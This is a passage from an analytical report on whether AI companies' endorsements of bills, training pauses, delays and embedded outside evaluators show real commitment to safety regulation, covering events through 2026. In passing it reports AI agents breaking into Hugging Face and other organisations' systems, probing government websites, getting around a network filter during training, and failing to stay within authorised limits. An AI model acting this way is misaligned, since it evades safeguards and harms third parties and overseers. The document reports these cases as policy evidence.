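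A company that only wanted a weaker bill could have stopped once it had the amendments. Anthropic also wrote a mostly favourable letter while the governor was undecided, which made the bill somewhat more likely to become law. The letter is evidence that Anthropic would accept compulsory plans, audits and liability. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a regulator with the power to stop a release, since Amodei listed enforcement before harm among his remaining concerns. He thought prescriptive rules could make sense in perhaps two or three years, once best practices were better established. Two years had passed by August 2026, so Anthropic's response to the next strict bill will show whether immature science was its real objection.

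The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He said that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. The companies that opposed the bill had not asked for it to cover more models, so his explanation does not show how much their opposition influenced him.

### Which endorsements could have changed the outcome

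A company takes a bigger risk by endorsing a bill whose fate is uncertain than one that is almost sure to pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would cost a company $20 million. If the governor is undecided and the company's endorsement raises the chance of a signature from 50% to 60%, endorsing costs the company $2 million in expectation. If the governor is almost certain to sign and the endorsement raises the chance from 97% to 98%, the expected cost is $200,000. An opportunistic company that would gain $1 million worth of goodwill by endorsing would wait until the governor was almost certain to sign.

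The table applies this idea to SB 1047 and the rules that followed it.

| Rule | What it added for a company that already published safety plans | Notable support | Could the support have mattered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Audits, liability and court orders before harm | Musk and, with reservations, Anthropic, in August 2024 | Yes, the governor was undecided |
| EU code of practice | A recognised way to comply with duties already in the AI Act | Most large companies, in July 2025 | No, the duties applied anyway |
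| SB 53, California | Incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and fines for breaking a published plan | Anthropic, in September 2025, days before the final vote | Possibly |
| RAISE Act, New York | Incident reports within 72 hours | OpenAI and Anthropic, when the governor signed it in December 2025 | Hardly |
| SB 315, Illinois | Annual independent audits from 2028 | OpenAI, by July 2026 | Possibly |
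| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Standards for assessors and auditors, with no general duty to hire one | OpenAI, in September 2026, after both had passed | Hardly |

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, left out the audits, liability and shutdown requirement of SB 1047. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on September 8, saying it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other companies already followed. The bill did add some duties, such as giving the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models used only internally. A year earlier, Amodei had judged that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but Anthropic now described that bill as plagued by prescriptive technical mandates.

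OpenAI was less welcoming while SB 53 was pending. OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom that August, warning against a patchwork of state rules and asking him to harmonise California's rules with national and global standards. A year later, the company listed SB 53 among the laws it had supported. Outsiders who read only the later statement would not know that OpenAI had asked for a different approach while legislators could still change the bill.

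A bill can change before companies support it, as New York's RAISE Act did. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, the version that the legislature passed required companies to ensure their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in losses. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned in June 2025 that the bill's fines could threaten smaller companies, although it covered only very large developers. The governor then agreed with legislators to bring the law closer to California's and drop the duty to prevent unreasonable risks. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support in December, after these changes had made the law milder than the version Clark criticised.

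OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole EU code of practice in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and rejected those on transparency and copyright, so its signature is almost as much evidence of willingness to accept safety rules as a full one. Both are weak evidence, though, because the act's duties applied anyway and signing mainly gave companies an easier way to prove that they complied. Meta's refusal is somewhat more informative, since Meta gave up this advantage to avoid the code's more detailed requirements, but it still had to obey the act.

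Illinois's SB 315 required more of companies than California's SB 53 or the final RAISE Act because it added annual outside audits. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026), even Nathan Calvin, a frequent critic of OpenAI, said the company's endorsement of the bill had pleasantly surprised him. Politico also described the endorsement as part of a backup plan in which Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was trying to set national policy state by state because the industry's campaign for a favorable federal law was failing. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) called this "reverse federalism". If the states adopted matching laws, Congress could later turn them into a national standard. This strategy gave OpenAI a reason to support the Illinois bill even if it didn't want audits, though it could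 have tried to persuade Illinois to copy California's law, which doesn't require them.

OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9, 2026, after all four had passed the legislature. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for organisations that assess AI risks, but Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes that the law does not itself require developers to hire them. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and requires them to be independent.

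Endorsing the other two bills earlier would have told outsiders little about OpenAI's attitude to safety regulation, because AB 1864 applies to companies that make synthetic DNA or the equipment for producing it, and SB 1119 concerns children who use companion chatbots. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not previously endorsed some of the four bills and said that a recent jump in AI capabilities had changed its mind. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI had also lobbied against some of them. If so, OpenAI changed its position more than its own account suggests, but the change came too late to affect the legislature's votes.

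### Federal rules and preemption

Many technology companies want Congress to preempt state AI laws, which means passing a federal law that overrides them. They argue that complying with fifty sets of rules would waste money and slow innovation. Critics fear that Congress would replace strong state protections with weak ones or none. A company's position on preemption is therefore hard to interpret unless outsiders know what the federal law would require.

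The early proposals to preempt state AI laws offered almost nothing in exchange. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Amodei had publicly opposed the ban and called for a federal transparency standard. That December, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws they considered onerous. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes opposition from governors and lawmakers in both parties. By May 2026, policy analysts saw the major technology firms increasingly lobbying Congress for preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

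In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that combined preemption of state law with real duties for large developers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that these developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. For three years, states could not regulate how companies built models, but they could still regulate how people used them. The federal audits would have been twice as frequent as those in Illinois, but they too would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Both a committed company and an opportunist that expected Congress to let the duties lapse could have supported this exchange. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to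 Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft into separate bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the act would require safety plans, incident reports and independent reviews, and that federal rules would replace the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

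OpenAI made its strongest statement in September, when Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do, including common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, he urged Congress to act before it adjourned in December and wrote that governments should set safety standards for when development must slow or stop. Zvi Mowshowitz had already found more than he expected in OpenAI's plan for such a federal law. His *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes a summary in which a federal testing centre would have to evaluate the most capable models.

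The timing suggests several motives. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, public concern was growing, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. NDTV reported that critics close to the White House suspected OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting rules that would raise costs for smaller competitors. Lehane's proposal partly answers that suspicion, because it would apply only to the few companies with the most capable models. He wrote that OpenAI expected to support legislation that materially raised safety standards, but he did not commit it to a particular bill. Without a specific bill, outsiders cannot tell how large a penalty or how much government control OpenAI would accept.

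The FRONTIER Act may soon provide one. As introduced, it would have prevented states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revision that would allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the revision would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

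This revision helps show why a company wants a federal law. One that mainly wants stronger safety rules can still support the bill, which now contains more of them, while one that mainly wants to escape state laws loses what it hoped to gain. Lehane wrote in September that harmonising the rules did not mean freezing them, which implies that OpenAI should accept the revision. If OpenAI instead asked Congress to restore the limit on state laws, outsiders would have reason to doubt that safety was its main concern. The same standard should apply to Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

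### Political money

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections, mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts. Leading the Future favours a single federal framework with light rules, while Public First supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Meta created its own super PAC, which *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes as partly an effort to counter state regulation.

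The reported amounts vary because some are pledges, some are donations and some are spending. Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments, but NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that it spent at least $54 million. Public First reported spending over $63 million. The table below draws on the NDTV Profit article, the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*.

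| Donor | Reported amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $20 million to the Public First network by June, and about $40 million in a later count | Los Angeles Times; Scripps News |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | $25 million to Leading the Future, and $50 million to all campaigns | Los Angeles Times; Miller and colleagues |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors in OpenAI | $116 million to all campaigns, mainly for Republicans | Miller and colleagues |
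| Elon Musk | More than $445 million to all campaigns | NDTV Profit |

Anthropic donated company money, whereas the Brockmans donated their own, and OpenAI emphasises that it is independent of Leading the Future. OpenAI's policy chief reportedly helped to conceive the group, so the two are not completely separate, but the Brockmans' personal gift does not prove the company's position. Anthropic also says that it is independent of the groups on its side, which have received millions more from donors whose names are not public.

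A company's position on a law can conflict with its leaders' political spending. In the race for a House seat in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost the primary in June. OpenAI now counts the RAISE Act among the laws it has supported, but its president helped fund the campaign against Bores.

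A donation is a visible cost, but it costs a committed company and an opportunist the same, so by itself it cannot show which one the donor is. It is also a sunk cost, so it does not make the donor obey a future law. The same donation to Public First could come from a company that wants strict rules, one that wants to shape mild ones, or one that wants to weaken a rival's friends in Congress.

The campaigns also don't show which rules the donors want. Many of the advertisements never mention AI. One praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies, and another told voters in Utah that Trump trusted their Republican representative. The winners' opinions are not a reliable guide either. Leading the Future supported Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who wants federal guardrails for AI, and Byron Donalds, a Florida Republican who later endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

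Who the money supports is more informative than the amount. Public First helped elect Wiener to the House, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that it gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. Wiener might propose something like SB 1047 again, so Anthropic took some risk of facing stricter rules than it wants. But it may also have gained access to a legislator who will help write those rules, and NDTV Profit notes that such access can help a donor block a bill or extract concessions.

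Political spending can also hurt donors in ways they did not plan. After Bores lost, many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's support for Leading the Future, and he withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. The investor Ron Conway distanced himself from the group in October. Employees can therefore punish an executive for his politics, at least when they care about the result and the facts are public.

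### Two cases

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 looks like commitment, because the company supported a binding law before the final vote. The bill had a realistic chance of passing, since Newsom's advisers had recommended a similar approach. Anthropic did not make its support conditional on preemption, and Amodei had opposed the proposed ban on state laws. The company's later donations favoured the bill's author. However, its decision in 2024 to join TechNet, a trade association that opposed SB 1047, points the other way.

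Other selfish explanations fit better. Complying with the law cost Anthropic little because it already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models. Rivals that did not publish these faced higher costs. Anthropic argued openly that the law would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by disclosing less. It also asked for more detailed disclosure of tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. These changes would have raised Anthropic's own costs, but probably by less than a secretive rival's.

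Anthropic may also have preferred SB 53 to something stricter. New York's original RAISE Act was still awaiting the governor's decision, and California's milder SB 53 became the model for its revision. The endorsement could also help with recruitment, since Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI. A company that follows its published plan can cite that in court if someone sues it.

SB 53 therefore resembles the mild bill in the earlier hypothetical industry, where 30% of companies were committed. OpenAI asked for a different approach, which suggests that not every company found it profitable to endorse the bill. If committed companies were twice as likely as opportunists to endorse it, an endorsement would raise the chance that a company was committed from 30% to 46%.

 

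OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is consistent with both opportunism and a commitment to safety regulation. It looks opportunistic because Altman had asked for licences in 2023, and a year later his company opposed a bill that did not go as far. But a committed company could also have had good reason to oppose the bill if it believed that only the federal government had the expertise to judge threats to national security. Amodei conceded in his letter that such matters might be best handled federally, but he doubted that Congress would act in time.

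If jurisdiction was OpenAI's real objection, it should have backed an equally strict federal bill. In the summer of 2024 it endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the federal AI Safety Institute a legal basis and promoted voluntary standards, but would not have required audits or stopped a dangerous release. Bad drafting does not convincingly explain OpenAI's opposition either, because the company remained opposed after legislators had removed the proposed agency and narrowed the scope for enforcement before harm occurs.

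In the hypothetical industry, 90 committed companies and 630 opportunists neither endorse the strict bill nor publish an equally strict alternative. Such a company has a 12.5% chance of being committed, down from 30%. The same arithmetic applies to Google and Meta if they offered no equally strict alternative.

OpenAI's later conduct complicates this judgement. By 2026 it was supporting state laws even though Congress had still passed nothing, so its objection to state regulation had not been a fixed principle. Lehane's explanation is that AI had become more capable, which would lead even a company committed to safety to change its position. But the industry's federal campaign had also failed and voters had become more worried, so an opportunist would have had reason to make the same change. SB 315 requires audits, as SB 1047 did, but OpenAI has not faced a vote on the feature that would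 burden it most, an official's power to stop a release. If the redrafted FRONTIER Act keeps its power to suspend dangerous models, a company that defends that power while the vote is still uncertain will have accepted a rule that an opportunist would want to remove.

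## Do delays, pauses and outside inspection show commitment?

Delays look like good evidence that a company takes safety seriously, because it loses sales by holding back a finished product but may lose nothing by endorsing a bill. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* makes this argument in a case study of language models that compares OpenAI's release of GPT-4 with Anthropic's release of Claude.

### GPT-4 and Claude

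OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023 with a long system card describing dangerous things the model had done in tests. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner accepted the card as a costly signal because OpenAI had spent months on the tests and then published unflattering results about its own product. But they thought the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 had overshadowed it. ChatGPT's success made other technology companies hurry to release their own chatbots, which undercut OpenAI's message of caution.

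Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, when competitors had comparable products. The three authors argued that Anthropic had made its concern for safety more believable by giving up early revenue instead of adding to the rush to release AI models. They classed the lost revenue as an instalment cost because Anthropic kept losing sales while it waited. Once Claude was on the market, however, the past loss gave Anthropic no extra reason to keep later promises.

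Outsiders can see when a company releases a product, but not when it would otherwise have released it. Suppose each month of sales is worth 10 to a company, and the company says it postponed a launch from March to June for safety reasons. The delay seems to have cost 30. If the model would not have been ready until May anyway, the delay cost only 10. If the company also used the time to learn from a rival's mistakes, the delay might have cost nothing. Anthropic was a small start-up in 2022, so it may have needed some of its delay that year to find computing power and customers.

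Even a real sacrifice is more direct evidence of caution than of support for regulation. Anthropic decided for itself when to stop waiting. A company willing to wait on its own terms may still resist a law that lets an official set those terms.

Toner was a director of OpenAI when the report came out in October 2023. The New York Times reported the following month that Sam Altman had complained to her that the report criticised OpenAI's safety work while praising Anthropic's. He told colleagues that criticism from a director could be especially harmful while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the report as academic research. OpenAI's leaders discussed whether to remove her from the board, but in November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and Toner left the board.

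Altman evidently thought that a think tank's interpretation of OpenAI's signals could influence regulators. The quarrel also suggests that outside evaluators could have trouble publishing criticism of a company they inspect, since Toner had more authority at OpenAI than they would and still met resistance over fairly mild criticism.

### Pauses after incidents

Several AI companies stopped training or withheld models in 2026, mostly because something had gone wrong. An opportunistic company would also stop a training run if the model had just attacked another company, since continuing could bring lawsuits and bans. A pause is evidence of commitment only to the extent that it goes beyond what the company needed to do to protect itself.

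In August, the month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models it was preparing for release. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says it also held back its largest planned run until August 28. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that several outside experts thought the break-in might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had promised to pause development until it had better controls. If they were right, OpenAI was doing what it had already promised. It began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, so it probably lost few sales, if any.

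The September halt covered more work. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no end date, saying it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. An open-ended halt could be much more expensive than a two-week one, but a company whose agents probe government websites also has strong legal reasons to stop them.

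Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. That is a safety problem but also a product fault, because few businesses would pay for an agent that might do things they had forbidden. OpenAI presumably lost revenue, though how much is unknown, but an opportunist that expected complaints and lawsuits would also have shelved the model.

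Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) announced that the company had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had entered other organisations' systems during such evaluations, so continuing would have exposed Anthropic to legal claims. Pausing the training environments may have slowed its research. Halting the evaluations was probably a much smaller sacrifice, and outsiders learned less about what the models could do as a result.

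Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat reported that he also implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. It is unclear how long the delay lasted, what it cost Meta, or whether Meta could have released the model safely any sooner. But his remarks show that a company can cite its own caution to argue that caution does not need to be imposed.

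Governments caused some delays. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These delays are not evidence of commitment, because the companies had no choice. They still matter for judging voluntary delays, because a company that expects officials to block a release loses little by postponing it.

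### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's delay of its next training run is harder to explain as self-protection. The company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November 2026 to January 2027. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one prompted the decision.

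Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next AI model by at least six weeks because it wanted time to protect its model weights better and improve alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

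Anthropic's net loss was smaller than six weeks of progress. It continued smaller research projects, which Amodei admitted would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Even an opportunist would value that work, because the model weights are the company's most valuable asset and a thief could copy them. And Anthropic lost less ground to OpenAI if OpenAI's training was still on hold.

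*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the new run begin. The post also gives a reason to believe the delay was real. Anthropic disclosed in the investor prospectus it filed on October 26 that it had recently delayed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there would have carried legal risk. It listed the delay among its business risks, so it was telling the people most likely to object that the delay could hurt the business.

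Customers noticed little of the delay, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading, although it held back the general release of some newer models. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning it publicised the training delay. This rise is poor evidence of whether investors expected the delay to cost little, because index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

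In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If so, Anthropic gave up more than it did in the Claude delay that CSET praised. But this delay has the same weakness as evidence, because only Anthropic knows how early it could have released the model. Mythos also had unusual hacking abilities, so an early release might have led to lawsuits or official restrictions.

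### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing development deliberately. Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

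The letter's signatories want an ability to slow down because they doubt that any company or country can do so alone. A company that stopped training would have no way to check that its rivals had stopped too, and might fall behind them. Experts told Nolan that the companies wanted a neutral, government-backed way to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. The effort has to be international because a slowdown only in America could benefit China.

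The letter doesn't oblige signatories to do anything. It sets no date or danger threshold, and its only request is to the government. A company whose leaders signed it could keep training models as fast as possible without violating any commitment.

Mowshowitz thinks this was good drafting, because people could sign without agreeing on whether to slow down now or how great the danger was. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI an extreme threat, objected that phrases such as "may need" understated the danger. The soft wording probably attracted more signatures, but it also means we can infer less about each person who signed.

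The employees' signatures are still informative, because these people can see how quickly AI is taking over research at their own companies. According to a count quoted by Mowshowitz, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages do not measure how worried each workforce was, because signing was easy at Anthropic, where the chief executive had also signed. Employees whose companies had not endorsed the letter took a greater risk of annoying their managers, so their signatures may be stronger evidence of personal conviction.

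Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic said its research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The company also said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. These endorsements were close to cheap talk. They would become more informative if the companies let researchers test verification tools in their data centres, which would take staff time and might expose secrets.

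The employees may have made it slightly harder for their companies to back out. If OpenAI later opposed a system for verifying slowdowns, some of the about 350 staff who had publicly asked for one might leave. Staff departures have been the most visible penalty for broken safety promises so far.

### Amodei's essay and the promise of embedded evaluators

Amodei went further on September 12, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

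Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that this step lets outsiders watch Anthropic but does not make it slow down. The second step would need an antitrust exemption for the companies from the US government, and the third would need China's cooperation. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, could therefore propose the two most expensive steps with little risk of having to take them soon.

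Amodei published the essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Some critics called it marketing, since a warning that AI is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. But a call for slower progress could just as easily have worried investors who were paying for fast growth. Outsiders cannot infer much from the timing without knowing which effect he expected.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

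The promise of embedded evaluators may be a better signal than a delay because it should burden an opportunist more than a committed company, like the year of outside inspections in the earlier example. How much more depends on what the evaluators can see and publish, whether they can delay a release, who pays them and who can dismiss them.

### The terms in practice

The table compares the terms Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, with those OpenAI gave its first four assessors. The Anthropic column draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The OpenAI column draws on OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and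 Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It also draws on accounts by two of the assessors, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI, from November 2026 |
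|---|---|---|
| Access to systems | Six people have office space, company computers and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Each project gets what OpenAI agrees it needs, such as source code, training data and unfinished models, but not internal Slack messages |
| Access to staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Only two groups seem able to talk to staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it has not approved |
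| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories; METR may publicly dispute them | Assessors will publish findings, and Apollo may explain the limits on its work |
| Power to delay a release | None announced | None announced |
| Money | Evaluators may not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially | OpenAI has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest |
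| Choice and duration | Anthropic chose METR and promised ongoing access | OpenAI chose the assessors; Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months |

The negotiations over publication are more revealing than the original promises. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. During the talks, Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings but kept one for evaluators in its lowest tier of access, such as SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews its work on biological and chemical weapons.

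METR used its freedom in November, the month Anthropic's shares began trading, when it published findings that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The result was awkward for a company that had called for slower progress, but Anthropic had already said publicly that AI was speeding up its research. Publishing something that Anthropic had denied or concealed would be a harder test of METR's freedom.

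OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that an "employee" who can talk only to approved colleagues and cannot read Slack has far less access than a real one. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Its terms may be more generous than Anthropic's in one respect, since OpenAI's assessors can see source code while Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models.

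Legal and political pressure also makes OpenAI's programme harder to interpret. California sued the company in the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A company facing such a lawsuit has good reason to invite respected outsiders in, whatever it thinks of regulation.

Some of the restrictions have an innocent explanation. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks neither company has delivered fully employee-like access, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to protect. If he is right, embedded evaluators are a greater burden on committed companies than Amodei's first essay implied, and opportunists can refuse access and give the same reason.

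Neither company has said that its evaluators can delay a release. The evaluators make it more likely that outsiders will discover a broken promise, but they cannot stop a company from breaking it. Amodei wants public authorities to have that power. The Decoder reported that he called in June for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, and in November he extended the idea to training and internal use. His position has become stricter since 2024, when he listed enforcement before harm occurs among his concerns about SB 1047. He has not given METR comparable power over Anthropic in the meantime.

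An evaluator that depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's rule against financial dependence addresses this, but it will be harder to apply to Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, because Faculty belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which might want other business from Anthropic.

The power to dismiss evaluators may matter even more. Amodei wrote of "permanent embedded evaluators", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, but Anthropic has announced nothing that would stop it from ending the arrangement. Nothing stopped it from withdrawing its pledge to pause, either. It would at least have to explain why METR had left. OpenAI can avoid even that by letting a six-week pilot expire, and assessors who hope for a second pilot may hesitate to publish harsh findings about the first.

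In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalise. One is an experimental 14-day wait after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the state of the art. During the wait, the company will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, but may use it for safety and security research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the minimum he recommends. A committed company might choose a shorter wait because its rivals have adopted none, but an opportunist could choose the same wait because it would lose little in 14 days.

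Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research. Embedded evaluators could make delays more believable. METR's staff could check whether researchers kept to the 14-day rule and whether the postponed training run began in January or later. If METR published its findings, outsiders would no longer have to rely on the company's account, as they did when Anthropic held back Claude.

### The White House Accord

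On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

The accord covers more companies than the promises by Amodei and Altman, but it requires less of them. An external auditor may visit occasionally and read what the company provides, whereas an embedded evaluator works alongside the staff. Signing also earned the companies goodwill from a president who opposed mandatory limits and whose officials had recently restricted their models. Both committed companies and opportunists had good reason to sign, so signing is weak evidence of commitment. Better evidence will come from how independent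 each company's auditor is and what the company lets the auditor publish.

When OpenAI announced its four assessors in November, it said that their work supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly meets those commitments, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge. A company that has made a strong promise alone can thus report its progress on a weaker one that every company has made.

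## Should a company promise in advance to join a nationalised AGI project?

The outside evaluators that AI companies let in during 2026 cannot stop a release, and a company can usually end their access. A company would give up much more by promising to join a nationalised AGI project, in which a government-owned or government-directed programme to build artificial general intelligence absorbs the private developers. The company would lose its independence if it kept that promise, and no safety law now in force in America or Europe requires that.

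The promise could still be poor evidence of commitment if the company expects never to have to keep it. Even a sincere promise could be bad for the public, because nobody knows in advance who will run the project or how carefully.

### What the company would be joining

Under full nationalisation, the state buys or seizes the AI companies and employs their researchers. This would be simpler for OpenAI or Anthropic than for Google or Meta, whose AI teams also build features for search, advertising and social media. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues for public ownership because he thinks oligarchs should not own a technology comparable to a weapon of mass destruction.

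Under government direction, the companies keep their shareholders, but officials decide which models they may train and who may use them. A government could get most of the control it wanted this way without buying the companies. There is no sharp line between this and strict regulation. Requiring a licence to train a model is regulation, but officials who approve each customer are helping to run the business.

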